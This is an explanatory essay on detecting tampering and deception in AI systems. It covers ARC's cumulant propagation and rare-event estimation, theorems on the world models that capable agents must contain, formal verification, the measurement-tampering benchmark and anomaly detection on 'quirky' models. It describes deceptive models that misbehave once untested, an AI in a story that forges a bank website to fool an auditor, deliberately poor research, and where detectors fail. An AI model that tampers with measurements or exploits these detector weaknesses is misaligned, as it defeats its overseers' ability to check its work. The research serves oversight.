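ARC's main success so far is with random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In these networks, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ARC's method passes a summary of all possible inputs through the layers, instead of individual inputs.

The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, and they measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

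Suppose a neuron multiplies two independent standard normal inputs by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds them. The sum has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After ReLU, the mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and the variance is about 0.34. We can calculate both without trying any inputs. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs. Their sum is nearly normal but slightly lopsided, and the third-order cumulants measure this lopsidedness. The calculation, called cumulant propagation, continues layer by layer until it gives the mean of the final output.

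Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, compare this method with ordinary sampling. For each particular set of random weights, they estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs. With n neurons in each layer and a fixed number of layers, they prove the following, ignoring constant factors:

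| Method | Mean squared error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | ε² | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant propagation | ε² | n²/ε² |
| Cumulant propagation with compact storage | ε² | n/ε² |

The last row requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². Both theorems assume that the neurons apply polynomial functions, which excludes ReLU, but the method also worked with ReLU in experiments. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling.

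The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the chance that a value inside the network exceeded 3, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero if the true chance is below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% even for chances around 1 in 570,000.

### From random networks to trained ones

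These guarantees don't apply to the vault's predictor, because it is a trained network. In a wide random network, complicated dependencies among neurons are small enough to ignore, but training can make a few of them important. A deceptive model might have three neurons that each detect a different sign that it is no longer being tested, and misbehave only when all three are active. A method that tracked only the usual low-order cumulants could miss this. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and the changes made by training to the harder inductive step.

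Research on trained networks has produced only limited results. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on language models with one to four layers and about a million parameters. The methods tested had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word, when the true rate was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use as much computation as about 100,000 runs of the model.

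The best method that used the models' internal activity split each sample's final-layer activity into two parts and assumed that they were independent. It could then combine every first part with every second part, so 100,000 samples gave 10 billion combinations. This beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to produce the word and then corrects the estimate for that bias. The method used only the last layer, so it was far from an explanation of the whole model.

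ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights after that layer. In 2025 it believed it could learn the necessary advice during training. The advice would describe a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC still needed an efficient way to sum the infinite series that gives the answer, except when the hidden layer was enormous.

No result yet comes close to explaining a large trained model. In June 2026, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He said continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

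### Watching structure form

ARC hopes to build the explanation while the network trains. According to a second version of the matching sampling principle, called "train and explain", for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant factor longer. The explaining algorithm uses the initial weights, the data and every update to revise π as the network changes. If explaining took as much computation as training, it would double the cost of the model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

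One reason to watch training is that the finished weights may be obfuscated. Another is that they may show no trace of how they were selected. Suppose a training algorithm tries thousands of random networks and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. The network's structure may not explain the high average, but an observer who had watched the search would expect it.

ARC's best guess is that the advice should describe the network in compressed form. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce all its weights. But running that program means repeating the training, so useful advice might also include longer programs that run faster. ARC acknowledges that these ideas are still far from worked out.

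The plan also requires access from the start of training. Matolcsi notes that a developer might offer ARC only a base model it had finished training years earlier. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan unworkable unless the developer agreed to train a new model from scratch.

### Matolcsi's doubts and Christiano's odds

Matolcsi's biggest worry is about facts that a network learns from the world. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a person with that name exists, so the weights contain no deeper reason for it. Anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But if they also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, they could miss a model that behaves well only until it can seize power.

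ARC's answer is to give the search for explanations a limited budget and reward it for explaining what matters most. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define that reward. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search rewarded for finding deeper explanations might spend its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the deception.

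A defender of ARC's approach replied that ordinary training already determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from general rules, so a well-designed search could divide them the same way. Matolcsi answered that training only has to make the model perform well, while the search must also uncover a scheme that has no effect on performance. This objection is serious because the explanation is meant to reveal hidden schemes.

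ARC has since suggested using samples to learn about the world, such as how often people ask for homework help, but never to judge how the model works. This is because training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the world's statistics to do so. The division is sensible, but ARC says it has spent very little time on the details.

Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation*, a post with the same title as Hilton's talk, also questions whether useful estimates are possible. He imagines a model that behaves well until somebody shows it the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number that nobody can yet factorise. Any test distribution people could construct would give those factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the model's chance of misbehaving would then be so close to zero that training the model to lower it would probably not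 remove the misbehaviour.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so that if gradient descent can find the behaviour, a similar search can find its explanation. He puts the second at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC's most ambitious goals a 10% chance of success. Matolcsi remembers his colleagues usually saying 10% to 20%, but he himself puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at about zero.

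Christiano is somewhat encouraged by the history of mathematics, in which people have explained thousands of surprising patterns that they found by hand. That record may overstate the chance of explaining trained networks, because mathematicians tend to work on patterns they have some hope of understanding, and gradient descent doesn't select for patterns that people can understand. If ARC's approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of his August 2026 post.

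## Can it be proved that a capable world model separates the two?

An owner who can't explain how a predictor works might still be able to prove that any predictor good enough to run the vault must represent a real diamond and a faked one differently. A reader of Christiano's 2022 post on the Fermat test suspected that such a proof exists. If it does, the owner could base the reward on that representation instead of on the footage.

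### Rewarding the inferred state

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes defining an agent's reward on the state of the world it infers from its observations. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then calculates its reward from the variables in that model. Hibbard was responding to the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent overwrite what its sensors report. An agent rewarded for its observations has an incentive to use the box. He compares his approach to his concern for his dogs, which he believes are resting in the kitchen, out of his sight. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

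In his main example, the environment has three switches, s, r and v, which normally repeat a cycle of seven configurations. At each step there is a 1% chance that s takes the wrong value. The agent sees s and v on a display, which it can overwrite, and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess of r, which it never sees. Two switches have only four joint settings, too few to produce a cycle of seven, so the agent infers that there is a third. Because r always equals the value s had one step earlier, an agent that keeps watching can guess correctly every time. If it overwrites the display for one step, its next guess is only 99% reliable, and if it does so for a long time, it can do no better than chance, so it leaves the display alone.

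Hibbard acknowledges that he offers examples, not a general proof. If the switches never misbehaved, an agent that had learned the cycle would lose nothing by blinding itself. The designer also has to describe the rewarded variable before the agent has learned any model. In the example, the description "the variable that the display does not show" works because exactly one variable fits it. For the physical world, Hibbard suggests using descriptions, images and recordings, and assumes that an algorithm can match them to the right part of the learned model. Most of the difficulty in the vault problem lies in that matching, because a photograph of the diamond fits "what the camera shows" as well as "what is on the pedestal".

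Everitt and colleagues develop the idea in their work on reward tampering, using a reward function that reads the agent's belief state, the internal summary of the past from which the agent forecasts future observations. They show that such an agent can lack any instrumental goal to alter its predictive model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model is private to the agent. But the reward function also has to read the belief state correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that the diamond is safe as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained one might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second.

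Another of their results shows that knowing a good reward function exists can be of little help. If some fixed course of action reliably completes the task, then some reward function avoids the tampering problem by rewarding only that exact course of action. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, it would reward an agent only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. A designer would have to solve the task before writing that function.

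### When a predictor can merge the two

A belief state can help only if it contains the relevant fact. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages it to track progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

Suppose the vault's system can wait, dim the lights or zoom in. In one history, the diamond is on its pedestal. In another, a thief has taken it and put a perfect picture of the original scene in front of the lens. The picture dims and enlarges exactly as the real scene would.

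| Action | Reading if the diamond is there | Reading if a picture hides the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | diamond | diamond |
| Dim the lights | darker diamond | darker diamond |
| Zoom in | larger diamond | larger diamond |
| Look behind the picture | diamond | empty pedestal |

If only the first three actions are possible, the two histories produce the same readings forever. A minimal predictor, which keeps only what it needs for its forecasts, can store both as "the camera shows a diamond". A reward function that reads this state can't reward one history and not the other, and more training on the same readings won't change this. A real network may well keep more than the minimum, but accurate forecasts alone don't require it to.

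Suppose the system now has a mechanical arm that can look behind the picture, and that half the histories are honest and half are thefts. A predictor that merges them can only forecast a 50% chance of an empty pedestal, while one that keeps them apart is right every time. Merging therefore adds one bit of prediction loss per look, the same as guessing a coin toss. If the arm looks in one training case in a thousand, the average increase is a thousandth of a bit per case, so training favours separation only weakly.

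When the arm does force the predictor to separate the two histories, the owner hardly needs to search inside the predictor. He can add a look to the end of each proposed plan and read the forecast, which will show an empty pedestal if a picture hides the theft. But this catches only tampering that the look would expose. If the thief also leaves a glass replica on the pedestal, the look shows a diamond in both histories, and the predictor can again represent them the same way. Some longer sequence of actions might expose the replica, but the owner has to know which sequence to ask about.

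### What robust agents must have learned

Several theorems generalise the argument from the mechanical arm. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, which doesn't affect the variables that determine its score. The agent must make good decisions after any "local intervention", a change to one variable made regardless of the others' values, and after any random mixture of such changes. It may be told which change has occurred.

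They prove that, for almost all such environments, the agent's optimal decisions determine the causal model of everything that influences its score. The model specifies which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the model recovered from them has slightly wrong probabilities and may omit weak influences.

The proof works by finding mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a camera will show a diamond after somebody hangs a picture in front of it, and let x be the unknown probability that the camera will show one. We mix this change with another that forces the screen to go blank, and find that the agent bets on a diamond only when the picture has more than a 62.5% share of the mixture. At exactly 62.5% the two bets are equally good, so 0.625x = 0.5 and x is 0.8. Other mixtures reveal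 other parts of the model.

This is encouraging for the vault. A predictor's score depends on the footage, which both the diamond and the picture influence, so a predictor that met the theorem's conditions would have to encode both. But the conditions are demanding, because the predictor must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones that never changed in training. The theorem also excludes decisions that affect the environment, such as the vault's, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to them.

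Recovering the model also doesn't by itself provide a test for tampering. To recover it, someone must specify changes such as "remove the diamond" in a form that the agent's decisions respond to. An owner who could do this for the vault's predictor would already have much of the translation he was looking for. The recovered model is implicit in the agent's decisions across a huge range of hypothetical changes, and the theorem doesn't identify any part of the agent's internal state that indicates whether the diamond is safe under the plan being considered.

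### What general agents must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goal instead of its environment. The agent sees the complete state of a finite environment with fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other. For each goal with up to n successive sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's choices alone are then enough to estimate the true probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

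The method again uses bets. Suppose the goal is to try a door 100 times, and the agent must first turn left to bet that it will open at most k times, or right to bet that it will open more than k times. If a competent agent turns right when k is below about 70 and left when it is above, the door opens about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

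With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for a 50% event is at most 0.075. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. A capable agent can therefore know little about rare transitions, which might include an unusual way for a camera to fail. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need to learn a world model.

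Their experiments suggest that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered models still had low average error, and this error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The most important assumption for the vault is that the agent sees the complete state. Such an agent would see whether the diamond was there, so no theft could be hidden from it. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with partial observations would have to learn about hidden variables. They also caution that their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's choices, but doesn't show how the agent uses it or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

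### Agents that cannot see everything

Two papers from early 2026 drop the assumption of full observation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which seems impossible because the agent can then learn nothing by looking.

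This is because Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true states, such as "the diamond leaves the room in at most 70 of 100 attempts". A blind agent can pursue this goal by moving at random for as long as it takes. Its only informed choice is the first one, when it commits to "at most 70" or "more than 70", and to choose well it needs the right probabilities from somewhere. It may then achieve the goal without ever receiving evidence of success.

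Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations. A blind agent always receives the same observation, so it can be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind it. The vault's planner is in a similar position because its goal is good footage, and the owner lacks the labels to train it on goals about the diamond.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) works with observations instead. A test is a sequence of actions and a set of readings that count as success, and the agent bets on whether the test will succeed. Two histories are distinguishable if some test has a different chance of success after each. Regret is the share of the best achievable success rate that the agent gives up. Nayebi shows that an agent with low average regret on a suitable collection of bets must have a memory that separates the histories those bets distinguish.

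The mechanical arm is such a test. Suppose it reports a diamond 90% of the time after an honest history and 10% of the time after a theft. The right bet wins 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%, so the wrong bet's regret, the share of achievable success it loses, is eight-ninths. An agent that merges the histories has to bet the same way after both. If the histories are equally common, it bets wrongly half the time and its average regret is about 44%. Any agent with lower regret on these bets must distinguish the histories.

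Average performance over many bets is a much weaker guarantee. If these two histories account for only one bet in a thousand, merging them adds about 0.044% to the agent's regret, so an agent with an excellent overall record could still confuse a theft with a success. Nayebi also states that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test, as the merged picture illustrates.

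Nayebi also proves that, even for an agent that sees the complete state, knowing the exact probability of every transition doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, bolting the door and barring the window might each stop half of all thieves. Those probabilities are the same whether the two measures stop the same thieves or opposite halves. An owner who wants to define tampering by whether this particular image would have appeared without the diamond may therefore need more than exact probabilities.

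### Matching concepts across models

Even if the predictor must represent the diamond, the owner has to match that representation to the human concept. *Natural Latents* (2025) presents conditions that guarantee that a latent variable, one that a model infers without observing it, can be translated between models with different concepts. An exact natural latent for two observed quantities has two properties:

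- Each quantity determines the latent's value without help from the other.
- Given that value, the two quantities are statistically independent.

Such a latent exists exactly when the quantities are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint that links them. Suppose two cameras show the same stone, each with its own random speckle. The constraint is that both must show the same object. We can identify that object from either camera, and once we know it, seeing one camera's speckle doesn't help us predict the other's, so the object shown is a natural latent.

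An exact natural latent of the camera readings cannot expose a perfect fake because, by the first property, each reading determines the latent's value. Two outcomes with identical footage must therefore have the same value, whether or not the diamond is there. The latent captures what the cameras have in common, which is the object they appear to show.

Replacing one camera with a scale helps only partly. While nobody tampers, the camera and the scale agree, and "the diamond is there" can be a natural latent of the two. When a thief hangs a picture in front of the camera, the readings conflict, so the camera no longer determines whether the diamond is there. *Natural Latents* says that the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate. An approximate latent might tolerate this conflict. If fakes make up one case in a thousand, the camera is still right in the other 999, but a planner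 that searches for good footage will concentrate on the fakes.

The owner might do better by looking for natural latents among the predictor's internal variables. If some of these variables describe different parts of the stone, he could infer roughly where the stone is from any one of them, even with a picture in front of the lens. He would still need to find the variables that describe the stone and not its image, and knowing that a natural latent exists isn't enough to locate them.

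### Proving that a plan is safe

Formal verification would let the owner prove something about an individual plan without having to prove anything about all capable predictors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. It compares AI systems to critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. Under the proposal, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety if the system is above some threshold of risk or capability.

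The usefulness of a proof depends on both the model and the specification. Suppose people write a model of the vault with separate variables for the diamond's position and the camera's image. The specification "the diamond stays in the room" then separates theft from success by construction, and the verifier will not certify a plan that loops the camera feed and lets the thief in. If the specification is "the camera shows a diamond", the verifier can correctly certify the same plan.

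Critics can object that nobody knows how to write an accurate model of thieves, computer chips and people. If the model omits that heat can corrupt a memory chip, a verifier may certify a plan that overheats the chip. A proof that limits the risk to one in a million gives much less assurance if there is a 1% chance that the model omits something the plan depends on. Searching through certified plans makes this worse, because the search can favour plans that succeed only where the model is wrong. A learned model might be more accurate, but it may have no variable that anyone can identify as the diamond.

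One reply is to require the proof to hold for a range of models instead of a single best guess. If heat can corrupt the chip in even one of them, the overheating plan is rejected. This makes the guarantee more robust, but it also rules out some good plans, and it can't protect against an effect that every model omits. The approach is more convincing for narrow tasks, where people can list most of what might go wrong, than for a system that acts freely in the world.

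Richens and colleagues accept that agents may become capable in environments that people can't yet model, and call this a major impediment to safety methods that need an accurate model. They propose extracting the model from the agent, since its accuracy should improve as the agent gets better at long tasks. The extracted model could supply probabilities that people don't know, but the theorem covers transitions between states that the owner can already name and the agent can observe.

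Those conditions are easier to meet inside a computer than in a vault. If a coding agent works in an isolated environment where its owner can read every file, the owner can specify that the agent must not change the tests. A verifier could then rule out that form of tampering if the isolation holds. It would not show that the tests measure what the owner wants from the program.

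## How well do detectors find tampering in experiments?

A proof needs a model of the world that people can write down. Where they can't write one, the vault's owner can train a detector on a real network and count its mistakes. Nearly all experiments of this kind use fixed data, with nothing searching for cases that would get past the detector. They are therefore evidence about whether an owner can find a working test, but they provide very little evidence about whether the test would still work against a planner that searches for such cases. The main experiments also used small language models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

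### A vault made of code

Roger and colleagues published the founding benchmark in 2023. It has four datasets of texts, each with several yes-or-no measurements and a true label that the detector never gets in training. Every measurement is correct in the trusted set, but some are wrong in the untrusted set, and the detector isn't told which. Among the cases where every measurement is positive, the detector must rank the genuine ones above the fakes.

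The simplest dataset turns the vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A protector's code runs, then a robber's, and the program prints the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. The case looks good if shine and hardness are both 5 and the description contains the word "Diamond". These two programs both look good:

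| Step | Genuine case | Fake case |
|---|---|---|
| Protector | Adds a piece of shiny glass after the diamond | Makes the shine check always return 5, puts a rock as hard as diamond in front, and makes the description always mention a diamond |
| Robber | Removes the last item, which is the glass | Removes the last item, which is the diamond |
| Left in the vault | Diamond | Rock |
| Measurements | All positive | All positive |

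A language model reads the program without its output and learns to predict the three measurements. Keeping track of the diamond should help the model predict them, and the detectors are meant to use any trace of this tracking inside the model.

The programs come from 29 easy templates, which never produce a successful fake, and 76 hard ones. Trusted cases use only the easy templates. The training data contain 5,000 trusted cases and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fakes and 40% are genuine successes. The test set leaves out cases where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it, such as when a protector guards the diamond and also rigs a check. Half of the generated data are of this kind, so the test omits many ambiguous cases.

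The other datasets are less like a vault:

| Dataset | Success means | Measurements | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | The diamond is still in the list | Three printed properties | Codegen, 350 million parameters |
| Stories | An AI system in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
| Text properties | A passage meets the last condition in a list of editing rules | Whether the edited passage has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | MPT, 7 billion |
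| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | Between 5 and 10 tests | Codegen, 2 billion |

In one story, the AI system tampers by building a counterfeit bank website and emailing the auditor that the bank has changed its address. Many honest plans in the untrusted stories also involve hacking or forgery, so a detector can't succeed just by flagging plans that sound criminal. GPT-4 wrote the stories and supplied the measurements and true labels.

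Anyone could therefore solve the stories by asking GPT-4. Roger and colleagues accept this but do not expect prompting to work when a model can infer more than people can. Human text contains no questions about a diamond whose answers needed superhuman understanding, so the model would probably report what people would believe. So they train smaller models on measurements, which makes the problem more like the one they worry about.

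### How the detectors work

One simple baseline is a model trained only on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements are positive, in the hope that it learns to track the diamond. Another is trained on all the data to predict the measurements, in the hope that its predictions will be less confident for fakes. Roger and colleagues also trained detectors on the true labels, which a real owner would not have, to estimate the best performance a detector could reach.

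Most of the other techniques fit a probe to a model that has already learned to predict the measurements. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results.

If a program fakes the shine and the description but not the hardness, the measurements disagree, which shows that something has interfered with them. "Probing for evidence of tampering" trains a probe to separate cases like this from trusted cases, then applies it to cases where every measurement is positive. The method assumes that successful and failed fakes look similar in the model's internal activations. On the vault task, it had an AUROC of 0.93, the best result Roger and colleagues give for it.

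"Dirtiness probing" trains a probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, which include both genuine cases and fakes. Although the probe learns to flag both, it may flag fakes more strongly because they are stranger to the model than unfamiliar genuine cases are. Its AUROC on the vault was 0.91.

"Probing after concept erasure" starts from the fact that fakes and genuine successes have the same measurements, so the measurements can't distinguish them. It finds the direction in the model's activity from the average untrusted case with a bad measurement to the average untrusted case without one. It scales this direction to length 1, giving n, and replaces each activity vector z with z − (z·n)n, which removes the part of z along n. It then fits a probe to what remains of the vectors in the trusted set.

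"Exclusion fine-tuning" retrains the whole model. The model keeps learning to predict each separate measurement on all the data, but it learns the overall verdict without the untrusted cases where every measurement is positive. Only in those cases can a successful fake teach the model to give a good verdict. Excluding them is meant to keep the verdict connected to the diamond but not to the signs of tampering. The method scored 0.89 on the vault. Training the verdict without those cases, and dropping the rest of the procedure, scored 0.90, so Roger and colleagues doubt that their explanation accounts for the result.

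### Results on the four datasets

| Dataset | Best technique | Compared with the simple baselines | Compared with training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Probing for evidence of tampering | Much better | Accounts differ |
| Stories | Probing for evidence of tampering | Better; some baselines rank fakes above genuine cases | Well short of a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering | Notably better | Not close |
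| Function correctness | A simple baseline | No improvement | A large gap |

Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how well the best techniques do on the vault. In their results, they write that no technique comes close to the detector trained on true labels, but in their summary and discussion they write that the best techniques nearly match it. In the discussion they also make this claim about the stories, but their detailed results and summary contradict it. The safer reading is that an owner without labels can do much better than the baselines on both datasets but still falls short of the detector trained on true labels, by an unknown amount on the vault and by a wide margin on the stories.

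The failures on the other two datasets may have two causes. Disagreement between the measurements is strong evidence of tampering in the vault, but a function that passes four tests out of five is usually wrong rather than tampered with, so a probe that learns from disagreement learns about ordinary mistakes. The models were also much worse at predicting the measurements in these two datasets, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.85, compared with over 0.9 for the vault and the stories, so they may not represent the facts behind the measurements either.

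An owner also has to choose a threshold without knowing which cases are fake. Roger and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores on the vault, treated the lower curve as the fakes, and chose thresholds that should have let 5% of fakes through. The two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. This is a good result, but it depends on having plenty of fakes in the data to fit the lower curve.

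Blocking most fakes could mean rejecting many genuine cases. If the scores for genuine and fake cases followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that let through 5% of fakes would reject about a third of genuine cases. In the hypothetical vault with 1,000 fakes for every genuine plan, about 75 fakes would still get through for each genuine plan that passed.

The vault results hardly changed on programs built from templates left out of the training data, which is encouraging for catching new kinds of tampering. They also hardly changed when Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords with arbitrary letters. This suggests the model relied much less on what it had learned about code than on patterns in the generated data, which real tampering may not have. With Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters, detection was worse and depended heavily on which templates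 were left out.

In the most informative variation, each story included a passage stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe for evidence of tampering then failed. Roger and colleagues suggest that it had learned to predict whether the overseer would find evidence, rather than whether tampering had occurred. A successful fake leaves no evidence for the overseer to find, so such a probe would classify it as genuine. The human simulator fails for the same reason. Training an entire model from scratch on the same labels worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.9 to 0.95 for some versions, but an owner would have to know to do this.

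### Why tampering might be easier than the general problem

Measurement tampering is a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation, which means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and hoping it becomes more accurate than those labels. Experimenters often use a small model as the supervisor, whose mistakes can be of any kind, and hold back the true answers to check the result. One hope is that the strong model represents the truth more prominently or consistently than the supervisor's errors, and rewarding confident answers sometimes improves accuracy. But a model trained on human writing, or on measurements that are often false, may represent "what people would conclude" as prominently as the truth.

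In measurement tampering, the measurements would be good enough if nobody interfered with them, so interference is the only kind of error the designer has to worry about. Roger and colleagues point to two features that a detector could use, both inspired by ARC's theoretical work. Botched tampering may leave measurements that contradict each other, and the probe for evidence of tampering tries to detect this. When tampering succeeds, the measurements agree for a different reason than in a genuine case, and exclusion fine-tuning tries to use that difference. Roger and colleagues think this makes the problem easier, but they call that view "quite speculative".

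The features also have to exist inside the predictor, not just in the world. A predictor might contain nothing that links successful tampering to failed tampering. It might also predict each measurement separately, without first determining whether the diamond is there. In the function dataset, a model could check only the lines of code that each test uses and never evaluate whether the function is correct.

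Critics find the definition of measurement tampering unclear. In the benchmark's own glossary, the same fake counts as gaming if the owner wrote down "reward the appearance of a diamond" and as reward tampering if he wrote down "reward a diamond". This makes it hard to say how measurement tampering differs from gaming in general, or how robust the measurements have to be. The function dataset adds to the confusion by including a fake that is meant to add two numbers but returns twice the first. Nobody interfered with the tests, but the fake passes because they only try 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, which is too weak a check to catch it.

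Critics also question how much a perfect detector would achieve. Roger and colleagues expect that it would let people oversee powerful systems on many tasks. In their example, an AI system runs a power plant, and the serious failures are concrete ones like hacking the electricity meters or buying power from elsewhere and reselling it. Critics reply that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important work people will want from advanced systems. Roger and colleagues concede that the method covers only concrete outcomes that appear soon, and that it might not expose a system that was deliberately doing poor research if people could judge the research only once it was complete. A power plant is a fair example of where the approach could work, but its outcomes are probably unusually easy to measure.

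The text-editing dataset's creators call it very artificial and convoluted. Its similarity to tampering is hard to follow, so its results are only weak evidence for or against the detectors.

### Quirky models

The vault detectors learn from untrusted data that contain some tampering. A harder test is to learn only from normal cases and flag anything the model handles differently, as the Alignment Research Center's mechanistic anomaly detection aims to do. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, describes models built to test this in its *mad research update*. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice". When it began with "Bob", they learned to use an unreliable rule that sometimes gives the right answer. The detector has to identify when the model is using Bob's rule.

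The early results were strong, but a detector could do well by noticing that the prompt did not say "Alice". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 names for each kind of character. They also trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on hard questions with the other twelve names of each kind. Detection stayed the same or got worse on every task except modular addition.

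The experiments used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on tasks that included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. A detector needed features that describe what the model is doing and a rule that scores how unusual those features are.

The simplest features were the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Attribution features estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if some activations were replaced, for example with their average. Probe-shift features estimated how much such replacements would worsen a probe's prediction of the model's answer.

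Mahalanobis distance was the most basic scoring rule. It measures how far a case lies from the trusted average, allowing for how much the trusted cases vary. Suppose one feature typically varies by 10 and another by 0.1, independently. A new case that is 10 from the average on the first and 1 from it on the second is 1 typical deviation away on the first but 10 on the second, so its distance is about 10. The local outlier factor gives a high score when a case lies in a more sparsely populated region than its nearest neighbours do. A third rule, quantum entropy, uses the unlabelled test data as well as the trusted data to find directions in which the test data vary more.

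| Features and scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |

These average AUROCs combine very different results across tasks. On squaring numbers, the detectors averaged 0.96 for Mistral and 0.97 for Llama. On city populations, they averaged 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than guessing. On sentiment, they were close to guessing for both models. Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on both the population and sentiment tasks, so the detectors missed a difference that was there.

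Other methods did poorly. A probe trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements averaged 0.64 on Mistral, although a similar probe had worked well in other researchers' tests on models with planted deceptive behaviour. Checking whether the model changed its answer when the question was rephrased scored 0.51.

Using several detectors at once gives less protection than one would expect from their number, because most of them drew the same distinctions. On Mistral, the scores of the two activation-based detectors in the table had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with a count of internal features that had never been active on trusted data. The attribution detectors were more independent, with a correlation of about 0.6, but simply combining them with activations did not improve performance.

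The successful detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where they differ. The owner wants this, because a fake gives the same output as a genuine success. But the detectors also scored well on modular addition with Mistral, which had barely learned to behave differently for Bob on that task, so they may have been responding to the kind of name in the prompt as well as to the rule the model used.

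Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may help in low-stakes uses but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones. Results were worse on Llama, the more capable model, which could mean that detection gets harder as models become more capable, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Comparing cases by disturbing the weights

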